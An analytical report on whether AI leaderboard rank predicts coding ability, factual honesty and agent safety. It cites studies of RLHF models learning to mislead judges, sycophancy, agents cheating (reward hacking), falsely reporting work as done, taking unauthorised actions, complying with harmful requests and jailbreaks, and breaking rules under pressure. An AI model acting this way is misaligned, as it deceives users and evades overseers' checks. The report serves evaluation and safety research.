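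| Steerability | Whether the user accepted a fix after correcting the agent | Covers every turn that Arena can judge, so getting it right first time counts |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needed to recover from a command-line error | Failures per command, as judged by a language model; renamed Bash Reliability |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that does not exist | No longer part of the score |

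The changes to Steerability on September 30 and to Bash Recovery on October 12 fixed a flaw in both signals, which had measured only what happened after a mistake. Random assignment does not make those moments comparable between models, because the model itself influences how many mistakes there are. Suppose model A makes mistakes in 10 of 100 tasks and fixes them in 5, while model B makes mistakes in 50 of 100 and fixes them in 30. The old scoring would give A 50% and B 60%, although B leaves mistakes unfixed in 20 tasks and A in only 5.

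On November 18, Arena introduced the Agent Arena Index, which gives equal weight to the four remaining signals. Its leaderboards now show points instead of percentages. Arena (2026) lists the August leader, Claude Opus 5 (High), with a net improvement of 12.19%, which is not comparable with a November score such as 1,487.

Scores can change even if their definitions stay the same. In June, GPT 5.5 (High) had a net improvement of 10.7% and GPT 5.5 without that setting had 7.5%, according to a copy of Arena's launch post. By mid-August the figures were 7.73% and 6.35%. The list had grown from 18 models to 49, and a stronger average model lowers every model's score. But that would lower both scores equally, and the gap between them shrank from 3.2 percentage points to 1.4. Chance or a change in the tasks would have to explain the narrower gap.

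These measurements are more relevant to buyers than chat votes are, but most still depend on what users notice. Among requests with several parts, agents left a part unfinished in 34% of cases and dropped one without saying so in another 8%. A user who overlooks the missing part may well click "approve". Arena may also switch to a different model mid-session if a response seems likely to fail, which could keep some failures out of the record.

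Rank does not carry over perfectly even between kinds of agent work. In August, Arena split its sessions into code, office work and general chat. Opus 5 (High) led overall and in office work, but GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) led in code and Opus 5 (Max) led in chat. Claude Opus 4.7 (High) was 8th overall but 3rd in chat. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT 5.6 Luna ranked more than twenty places lower in chat than in code.

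### The text and coding lists on one day

On November 22, 2026, Arena published both its text leaderboard and its *Coding Index* (2026), which covered agents' coding work across 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. The table compares seven models whose rank on both lists is known. The five leaders have the same effort setting on both lists, and the other two have no setting listed on either.

| Model | Place on the text list | Place on the coding list |
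|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 9 | 10 |
| Beam 1.0 501B A23B | 117 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 149 | 65 |

The first five are in the top ten of both lists. Among themselves, Carbon is first in text and fourth in coding, Fable 5.2 is fourth in text and first in coding, and the other three keep their places. The squared differences add up to 9 + 9 = 18, so

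ρ = 1 − 6 × 18 / (5 × 24) = 0.10

Two random orderings of five models would agree at least this well 47.5% of the time. Adding Beam and Nemotron raises the correlation to 0.68, although the order of the five leaders doesn't change. An eighth model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, has a score on both lists but no stated rank. It scores well below the five leaders on both, and including it would raise the correlation to between 0.71 and 0.79, depending on where it ranks among the weaker models. The higher correlations mostly reflect the gap between the leaders and the rest, as expected from range restriction.

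Even the correlation of 0.10 may overstate how well text rank predicts coding rank, because the five models had to do well in coding to be included. Gemini 4 Argon (High) is second in text but outside the top 15 in coding, and adding it lowers the correlation to −0.26. Nine of the ten text leaders have appeared on Agent Arena at the same setting, and four of them are now outside the coding top 15. If all four are still on the coding list, the correlation for the nine is between −0.12 and 0.27, depending on where the four rank. So among the leading chat models, text rank was almost no help in predicting which would be the better coding agent.

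Carbon also ranks first on Arena's text list for software and IT prompts, so the mismatch is not simply due to comparing general chat with coding work. OpenAI has six of the top 15 places on the coding list and none on the general text list.

One likely reason is that agents can put much more work into a task. Fable 5.2's median coding task took an hour and cost $33.11, while Carbon's took 17 minutes and cost $2.17. In text chat, their median costs were $0.24 and $0.05. Effort settings also affect scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,329 on the coding list at its maximum setting and 1,244 at its high setting, which cost about a fifth as much. Matching models by name alone would therefore have mixed differences in effort with differences in how well rank carries over.

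Which model ranks first also depends on the outcome a buyer cares about. Fable 5.2 leads the coding list by 107 points, which can't be converted into a win rate because the index does not come from votes between pairs. But on Task Completion alone, Sonnet 5.5 (Max) is first with 1,346, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 1,338 and Opus 5.5 (Max) with 1,334. Fable's large overall lead comes from the other three signals, which are praise, steerability and command-line reliability. A company that mainly wants users to confirm that the job is done could use Sonnet at about a quarter of Fable's cost per task.

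## Does rank carry over to honesty?

A user can often run a program to check whether a coding agent has done its job. Checking whether an answer is true is harder, because people mostly ask questions they can't already answer. On Arena, a model loses votes for a false statement only if voters notice it. Votes may therefore be a poor measure of how often a model makes false statements, or of whether it expresses uncertainty when it lacks the answer.

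### A guess against an admission

Suppose visitors ask 100 questions to which neither of two models knows the answer. Model A guesses every time and is right 20 times. Model B always replies that it doesn't know. Voters catch 30% of A's 80 errors and give those 24 votes to B. They miss the other 56 errors and vote for A on those questions and on the 20 it guessed correctly. A wins 76 of the 100 votes, which corresponds to a rating about 200 points higher than B's.

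If p is the chance that a guess is right and c is the share of errors that voters catch, then

A's share of votes = 1 − c × (1 − p)

| Errors that voters catch | Votes for the guesser | Guesser's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 | 424 |
| 30% | 76 | 200 |
| 50% | 60 | 70 |
| 62.5% | 50 | 0 |
| 80% | 36 | −100 |
| 100% | 20 | −241 |

The advantage of guessing ends when voters catch 62.5% of the errors. If they catch fewer than half, a model gains votes by guessing even if all its guesses are wrong.

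The effect on a whole leaderboard would be much smaller, because models can answer most prompts. If a tenth of prompts were like these and the two models were equally good on the rest, A would win 52.6% of all votes and lead by 18 points. That lead is still almost as large as the gap between first and fifth place on Arena's November 2026 list.

The example also assumes that everyone who misses an error prefers a confident answer. If a quarter of A's 76 voters instead preferred B's admission that it didn't know, A would win 57 votes and lead by 49 rating points on these questions. Style control might remove some of that lead, since an admission is usually shorter than a guess, but it doesn't adjust for whether a date is correct.

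### Training that made errors harder to catch

The share of errors that people catch also depends on how the developer trained the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a language model to score well with a reward model, which predicts people's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes answers more correct or only more convincing.

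In one task, a small Llama 2 model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. One version was trained with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, and another with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. In a second task, a small coding model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each program.

The team then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, could see the passage, and earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The table shows how often the judges accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

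| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions about a passage, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training the models on Arena votes barely improved their accuracy, and people caught only about 30% of their errors, the same share as in the example above. When the team rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the models' errors misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward probably caused the earlier results.

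The trained models had become better at arguing for wrong answers. They contradicted themselves less often, invented statistics and picked out convenient passages. The coding model wrote programs that were hard to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

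These catch rates may not apply to Arena. The models were small and had to choose an answer, with no option to answer "I don't know". The judges also saw one answer at a time, while an Arena voter sees two and may notice that they disagree. But Arena's voters aren't paid for being right and often have no passage to check.

### Citations that do not support the text

Answers with links to sources should be easier to check. Between March and May 2025, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web (*Search Arena*, 2025). They extended the Bradley-Terry model with terms for citations, much as style control adds terms for length, and found that voters tended to prefer answers with more citations.

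For about 800 conversations, the team used a language model to compare each cited web page with the claim it was meant to support. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, or about 50 and 47 rating points if they are on the same scale as Arena's style coefficients. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters thus favoured answers with irrelevant citations about as much as answers with supporting ones, which suggests that few of them opened the links.

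The result is a correlation, and answers with many links, like long answers, may also be more thorough. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were on a related topic or came close to supporting the claim, so a voter could reasonably find them helpful.

Miroyan and colleagues also found signs that voters reward better information. They entered one Gemini model in ordinary text battles with and without web search, and hid the search version's citations. Voters split almost evenly overall, with 143 votes for the search version, 156 for the other and 245 ties. On factual look-ups, however, they preferred the search version by a statistically significant margin. The team attributes this to more precise figures, dates and names. Such details are useful when they are true, but the model in the RLHF experiment learned to invent them.

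### Popularity and factual accuracy

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI-testing company Giskard, measures factual reliability directly. It covers 17 models in English, French and Spanish. Some questions contained a false premise, such as that a foreign country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. Asked which country, the model in a sample answer named Italy and described a secret agreement between the two countries' leaders. In other tests, models had to refute conspiracy theories or use software tools when the request left out necessary information.

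*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) compared the scores with Chatbot Arena ratings and found weak negative correlations for all three kinds of test. It concluded that popularity does not guarantee factual reliability. That is a fair reading, but the data do not show that popular models are less reliable. The paper gives no coefficients, and with 17 models, a correlation of −0.2 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.3.

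Giskard's later results were more favourable to Arena. In December 2025, *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reported that Arena ratings strongly predicted resistance to hallucination, the stating of false or invented information as fact. The new tests included models that reason at length before answering. The article contradicts itself on misinformation, which it tests with false premises. It says in one place that more capable models do better on these tests, and in another that the results have "almost no link" with Arena ratings.

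In the newer results, the latest flagship models were also not significantly more factual than their predecessors from 18 months earlier, although voters had come to prefer newer models. If ratings are only weakly linked to misinformation, they may reflect a model's knowledge more closely than its willingness to correct the user. Berenstein plausibly suggests that voters reward models that don't contradict them, but Phare did not test how people vote.

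Reliability also depended on the wording of the request. In the first round, 10 of the 17 models were significantly less likely to refute a false claim when the user sounded confident, and accuracy fell by up to 15%. Instructions to be brief made 11 models less resistant to misinformation, by up to 20%. Correcting a false premise often takes a sentence or two of explanation, so a company that tells its chatbot to keep answers short may get more falsehoods than the same model produced in testing.

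### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the release. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how people use the model. The users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, a decision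 it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI thus relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to decide whether it was ready for release, and a test that shares a bias with the training reward is unlikely to reveal that bias.

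OpenAI did not publish the test results, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the flattering version. The users were also ChatGPT customers rather than Arena voters. But both tests record immediate reactions. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. An Arena vote usually comes after a single exchange, before the user has had time to act on bad advice.

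### Different habits at the top of the list

The example of the two models suggests that leaderboards should favour models that guess, but recent results show that a model can reach the top without doing so. The evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced in November 2025. A model gains for a correct answer, loses for a wrong one and gets zero for declining to answer:

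score = percentage correct − percentage wrong

On the 100 questions in the example, the guesser would score −60 and the frank model 0, although the guesser won 76 votes. Under this rule, guessing raises a model's score only if more than half its guesses are right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test came out. The best score was 13 then, and 44 by September 2026.

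The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions on which a model guessed instead of declining, out of those it failed to answer correctly. The rates for the first three models in the table come from Artificial Analysis (October 2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, and the fourth comes from Artificial Analysis (November 2026), *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*.

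| Model | Guess rate | Arena text rank in late October | Rank on November 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 1 (October 22) | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 1 (October 28) | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 2 (October 22) | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | not in the top 15 | not in the top 15 |

On October 22, the leaderboard LMSYS founded ranked Argon first with 1,517 points and Opus second with 1,509. At those ratings, Argon would win about 51 of every 100 votes between them. Voters liked the two models almost equally, although Opus guessed on half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly and Argon guessed on only one in 25.

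The comparison is inexact because Artificial Analysis tested Opus at its maximum effort setting, while Arena lists it at the high setting. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been missing from the top 15 only because Arena had not yet listed it. The two models with the lowest guess rates rank highest, but four models are too few to show that voters prefer models that decline to answer.

Another model near the top of Arena's list guessed even more often. In a September 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort answered 67% of the questions correctly and scored 43, so it must have been wrong on about 24% of all questions, or roughly 73% of those it failed to answer correctly. The firm removed some of the easier questions from the test in October, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the figures in the table. Fable 5.1 ranked fifth on Arena's text list on October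 22 and ninth a month later.

Questions that neither model can answer may be too rare on Arena for guessing to matter much. Suppose they make up 5% of prompts, and voters catch 30% of errors, as in the example. On about half of those prompts, Opus would guess and Argon would decline, which would gain Opus only about 4 rating points overall. A small advantage in writing or coding could outweigh that.

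A low guess rate does not make a model knowledgeable. The lowest rate in the September snapshot, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A buyer needs to know both how often a model answers correctly and how often it guesses when it doesn't. If two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, but one guesses on 59% of the rest and the other on 4%, their scores are 36 and 58.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the model is used for. AA-Omniscience deducts as many points for an error as it awards for a correct answer, which may suit casual research. If an error in a legal brief does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

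## Does rank carry over to refusals and agents' conduct?

A false answer usually does harm only after someone relies on it. An agent can do harm itself, for example by deleting a file, and any model can help its user to harm somebody else. A company that gives a top-ranked model access to its systems without further tests is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. Voters prefer the model to its rivals.
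2. Their preferences take safety into account.
3. The votes cover the situations in which safety matters.
4. A model that behaves well in those situations will behave well in others.

The first premise holds when a model's lead is wide and based on enough votes, but it is little help in comparing closely ranked models. The other three premises are harder to defend.

### Harm to people who do not vote

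Voters have reason to prefer safe models, but only when they notice the harm and are the ones who suffer it. A user who notices that an agent has deleted their files or lied about finishing a job will probably vote against it. But a model that refuses to help with a scam will probably lose the vote of the person who asked, even though the refusal protects the victim.

Harmful requests are too rare to affect ratings much. For a safety test in December 2026, Arena picked 735 harmful requests out of 180,000 real conversations, or 0.4%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). If harmful requests made up that share of all prompts, a model that refused every one and won only 10% of those votes, against a model equally good at everything else, would win 49.84% of votes overall instead of 50%. That would lower its rating by about one point. A model's rank is therefore almost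 no evidence of whether it refuses harmful requests.

### When better models are also safer

Rank could predict safety even if voters ignored safety completely, because voters tend to favour capable models, and a capable model may be better at identifying what it is allowed to do.

A Princeton University leaderboard, *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)*, supports this. It scores AI agents doing airline customer service on how well they do the job and how often they break the airline's policy or produce harmful content. Among the first 11 agents listed, success rates ran from 32% to 59% and safety scores from 0.82 to 0.97, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.81. The link makes sense because an agent that misreads the refund rules will often both fail the customer and break the policy.

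A companion list, *Safety on GAIA*, doesn't show the link. It uses questions that require web searches and other tools. The first 11 agents listed answered between 20% and 75% of questions correctly, but all had safety scores of 0.99 or 1.00, probably because looking up facts gives an agent few chances to break a rule.

Ren and colleagues (2024) studied the same link across many safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. Many scores closely followed general capability, as Petrova and Burden (2026) recount in *Pressure Reveals Character*. One example was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat falsehoods. Developers could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that measures power-seeking and unethical behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative. These results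 cover models from 2024 or earlier, but they suggest that a preference ranking could predict some kinds of safety and not others.

Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog distinguishes between a model that assists with something harmful because it fails to recognise the harm and one that recognises the harm and assists anyway. Greater ability should help a model to recognise harm, but it will not stop a model that assists despite recognising it, and it may make that assistance more effective.

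### A general factor in 904 scenarios

Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to attackers and acceptance of human correction. Their 904 scenarios put models under pressure with conflicting instructions, simulated tools and conversations that escalated over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the results from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or higher counted as a pass.

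| Model | Place among 24 | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 90.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6 | 70.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 62.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 24 | 42.8% |

Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others. Petrova and Burden describe this as a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests. Self-preservation was the exception, since models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on the general factor.

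If such a factor exists, a few good safety tests can help predict the results of others. A preference rating could do the same only if it also correlated with the factor, and results from some well-known models suggest that the correlation is weak. In December 2025, Arena's voters rated Grok 4.1 and Opus 4.5 within five points of each other in general chat, but Grok failed a third of the scenarios and Opus a tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro had shared first place on LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* earlier that year, but it passed slightly fewer scenarios than the much older GPT-4o.

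Capability does not fully explain the factor either. The stronger or larger models passed more scenarios among Google's four models and Alibaba's three main Qwen3 sizes, but the largest of Mistral's three models passed the fewest. The developer's approach to safety training may matter more, since training against several kinds of misconduct at once would produce a general factor even if capability had no effect. The statistical evidence is also thin, because the analysis covers more behaviours than models, and the 24 models come from only nine developers.

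The AI judge came from the same model family as the top two finishers, which is another reason for caution. Across 50 conversations, its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average scores of human raters, but the judge and the raters often disagreed about which faults had occurred. Petrova and Burden found negligible bias towards Claude models, but Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. Such a bias could affect the three-point gap between Claude and GPT-5.2, but it could hardly explain the 47-point gap between Claude and Mistral Large 3.

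### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena collects data on agents that its chat votes don't provide. People bring it real jobs and often ask the agent in their opening message to work on its own, which is the best argument that Arena covers the relevant situations. But none of the five signals Arena used when it launched its agent leaderboard measured whether an agent refused a harmful request or stayed within its permissions. An agent could earn approval, praise and a clean command-line record while doing something the user never saw.

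On October 8, 2026, Arena filled part of this gap with its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. Arena lists three kinds of failure that it measures:

- Unauthorised actions are things the agent does without being asked, such as deleting files.
- False attribution means crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source.
- Deceptive completion means falsely reporting that work is done, such as claiming a check that never took place.

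Arena says it created the index because fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. Real sessions contain fewer signs of a test. Arena found that alignment improved from one generation of models to the next, but even the leading models still failed in serious ways.

According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on Arena's finances, OpenAI took several of the top places, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. The order was different on Arena's coding list in November, where Opus took second and fifth place at two effort settings, Fable 5.1 was tenth, GPT-6.1 Sol was 13th, and Grok 4.7 was outside the top 15.

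Calculating a rough correlation requires assuming that GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the OpenAI models above Opus and that "Claude Fable" meant version 5.1. The alignment order is then Sol, Opus, Fable, and the coding order is Opus, Fable, Sol. The rank correlation is −0.5, but this is hardly evidence of anything, since half of all possible orders of three models would give a correlation at least as low.

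### Agents that cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measures a related kind of misconduct. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task instead of doing the work. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, and the test covers 20 models. Four of the newest also have places on Arena's coding list:

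| Model | Place on the coding list | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 4 | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 6 | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 11 | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 15 | 18.6% |

Neon ranked above Astra but cheated ten times as often. In this small group, the developer predicted cheating better than rank did, because both OpenAI models cheated in about 1% of runs and both Google models cheated much more.

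Rank looks more useful when the models differ widely in ability. EuroSafeAI, a research group, scores models on dimensions derived partly from the European Union's AI Act. Six models on its *Research Output* page also appeared on Arena's first agent leaderboard in June 2026, where they ranked between first and 16th out of 18. The six models were in the same order on both, except that DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash swapped places.

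| Ranking of agents | Safety measure | Models in common | Rank correlation | Random orders that agree at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Arena, June 2026 | EuroSafeAI | 6 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Arena coding list, November 2026 | Reward hacking, Gray Swan | 4 | 0.40 | 38% |
| Arena coding list, November 2026 | Arena's Alignment Index | 3 | −0.50 | 83% |

The correlation of 0.94 uses GPT-5.5's result at high effort, and falls to 0.89 with its result at the ordinary setting. This is evidence that strong agents can also score better on safety. But the models in the two lower rows all come from near the top of a list of 69, and any correlation is harder to see across such a narrow range. A buyer choosing among leading models is also comparing models within a narrow range.

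Attacks by people show a similar contrast between the extremes. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November, participants tried to get 24 models to break their rules. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break, and in 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Terra was ninth on Arena's coding list and Nemotron 65th. Nemotron's weights are public, and *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst on Gray Swan's tracker. Part of any link between rank and safety may therefore reflect the difference between open and closed models.

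### Refusing in words and refusing in practice

Most leading models refuse a plainly worded harmful request. The *HarmBench* entry in AIMS, a Stanford catalogue, lists this well-known test of 400 such requests as saturated after 81 models, meaning that scores no longer separate the good models from one another. A leaderboard ranking therefore cannot predict differences between those models on this test.

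Agents with tools are easier to tell apart. On December 3, 2026, Arena published a preview of an agent safety leaderboard covering 15 open-weight models. It ran each of its 735 harmful requests five times per model in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other AI models judged whether the agent had helped. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. On average the agents complied in about 15% of runs, but the range was wide:

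| Model | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 3.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 8.4% |
| M3.1 Flash (MiniMax) | 44.2% |

Sampling error cannot explain differences this large. Even if the five runs of each request always gave the same result, the standard error of MiniMax's figure would be less than 2 percentage points.

Only one of the three models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is on Arena's November coding list, where it ranked 24th, and one model is not enough to calculate a rank correlation. The safest model, which was the best at refusing, is not on the list, but its predecessor, Inkling-Small, ranked 68th out of 69. If the new version is still a weak coding agent, few buyers would pick it for its rank.

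Compliance also depended on the request. Agents went along with 18.9% of fraud requests and 11.6% of those involving cyberattacks. When Arena counted all five attempts at the same request, average compliance rose to 28.8%, and MiniMax's rose to 68.3%. 凤凰网 describes this as persistence wearing down the models' defences. However, no person followed up on a refusal in the test, so the higher figures are probably the share of requests that succeeded at least once. If every request had the same 44.2% chance with MiniMax, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed

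1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵ = 95% of the time

The actual figure of 68.3% is much lower, so some requests must nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail. A compliance rate measured on one set of requests may therefore be badly wrong for another.

Agents that began by calling a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, while those that began with text complied in 2.1%. In 29.5% of cases, an agent refused only after it had taken some action. Chat votes are based only on the text, so they would miss this failure. Arena plans to test closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in the same way, which would allow a proper comparison with its preference rankings.

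### How much a refusal is worth

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the firm's Safety Index on December 1. The index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects, because a model could otherwise get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals.

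The relative weight given to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. On a weighted average, B ranks higher unless refusing harmful requests makes up more than about 80% of the score. A children's education service and a security research firm could reasonably want different weights.

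The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons capable of mass casualties. It leaves out bias, manipulation and most questions of privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context. Tests for malicious tool calls and deception are planned for later versions. A high score is therefore evidence about refusals, but little evidence about whether an agent will stay within its permissions.

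Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without separate safety filters. This sensibly imitates a determined attacker, who can run an open model without a filter. But a company that adds a good filter to an open model may get safer results than the model did in the test.

### Failures too rare for votes

Some failures are so serious that a company needs to know about them even if they almost never happen. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers without an incident. If its true incident rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^10,000. The highest rate that would still produce one 5% of the time satisfies

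(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

and p comes to about 3 / 10,000, or one incident in 3,300 answers. A service that gives a million answers a day could have 300 incidents a day at that rate. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the model would need about 3 million answers without an incident.

Arena's Alignment Index averages about 3,300 sessions per model, so a failure that never appeared in a model's sessions could still occur in one session out of 1,100. That figure assumes that observers notice every failure. If they catch only 30%, even 10,000 apparently clean answers are compatible with a failure rate of one in 1,000.

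Ratings are even less sensitive to rare failures. If a model fails badly in one of every 3,300 answers and loses all of those votes instead of half, its rating falls by a tenth of a point. Detecting a gap that small against an otherwise equal rival would take about 42 million votes, more than four times as many as Arena's entire text leaderboard had in November.

Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary use, so testers create them on purpose. If harmful requests make up 0.4% of conversations, MiniMax's model would comply with a harmful request in about one in 550 conversations and Inkling 2 Small in one in 6,800. That difference would barely show in ordinary votes, but it was obvious in Arena's test of 735 requests. However, a targeted test does not show how often its situations arise in practice.

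In a British government evaluation, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took 19 unauthorised actions. Jungco (2026) reports in *AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests* that these included deception and attempts to plant malicious code. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that some of the actions took place online. These incidents show that agents from two leading developers can do such things, but the count isn't a failure rate and can't be used to compare them with lower-ranked models.

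### The same model in another setting

The general alignment factor is the main evidence that conduct is stable across situations. A ranking can also hold when conduct changes. If pressure doubled every model's failure rate, all of them would become less safe, but their order would stay the same.

Pressure seems to affect some models more than others. *When AI Seems Obedient, Hidden Alignment Risks Surface*, by Data Party THU, describes an automated test of nine models in 70 scenarios. Their average rate of risky behaviour rose 2.5-fold, from 21.7% under low pressure to 54.5% when pressure and temptation were both high, and some models' rates tripled. Stronger models tended to show larger increases, which is the pattern most likely to change a ranking based on calmer conditions.

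In its agent sessions, Arena found that agents that push back against users usually sound firm but give way under further pressure. A refusal that a user votes on after one exchange may therefore not hold in a longer conversation.

Individual models' results also change from test to test, and a model that usually behaves well in conversation may still break a rule to hit a target. Gemini 3 Pro came sixth out of 24 in Petrova and Burden's scenarios but did far worse on *ODCV-Bench*, which has 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. It committed serious violations in 71.4% of cases, the highest rate among 12 models (the lowest was 1.3%), according to the paper's abstract as quoted in Feedbagel's *New Benchmark Reveals High Rates of Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations*.

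OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one of the highest scores on Arena's agent leaderboard in August 2026. Two months earlier, the independent evaluator METR (2026) had detected a higher rate of cheating on software tasks by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. Yet Sol behaved better than its main rival, a Claude Opus model, in simulated business competitions run by the testing company Andon Labs. Sol approved about 71% of customers' refund requests, while the Opus model approved roughly 10%, according to the marketing firm Arcalea. The two models tied for first place. The METR and Andon Labs results don't contradict each other, because a model that cheats on programming tests may still treat customers fairly.

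GPT-6.2 Astra's results on honesty and conduct also differed. It often guessed when it didn't know the answer, but it had the lowest cheating rate of the four newest models Gray Swan tested.

Agents' failure rates can vary widely even within the same kind of work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched real coding sessions for severe overselling, such as declaring unfinished work complete. The rate was 1.8% in 4,788 sessions from the SWE-chat collection and 0.1% in 3,627 from Transluce, an AI research laboratory. The users, tasks and models may have differed, so the comparison does not identify the cause. Still, a failure rate from one sample could mislead a company whose staff work differently from the people sampled.

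### Agents in teams

Agents increasingly work in teams, and most of these tests examine them alone. Even if each agent rarely cheats, a large team makes it likely that at least one will. At the 0.8% rate that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that at least one of 250 independent agents cheats on a task is

1 − (1 − 0.008)^250 = 87%

This is only a rough guide, because a company's own tasks may lead agents to cheat more or less often than Gray Swan's scenarios do, and agents that can see each other's work may not act independently. A company that plans to deploy hundreds of agents together should therefore test them together, including in runs where one agent has already cheated.
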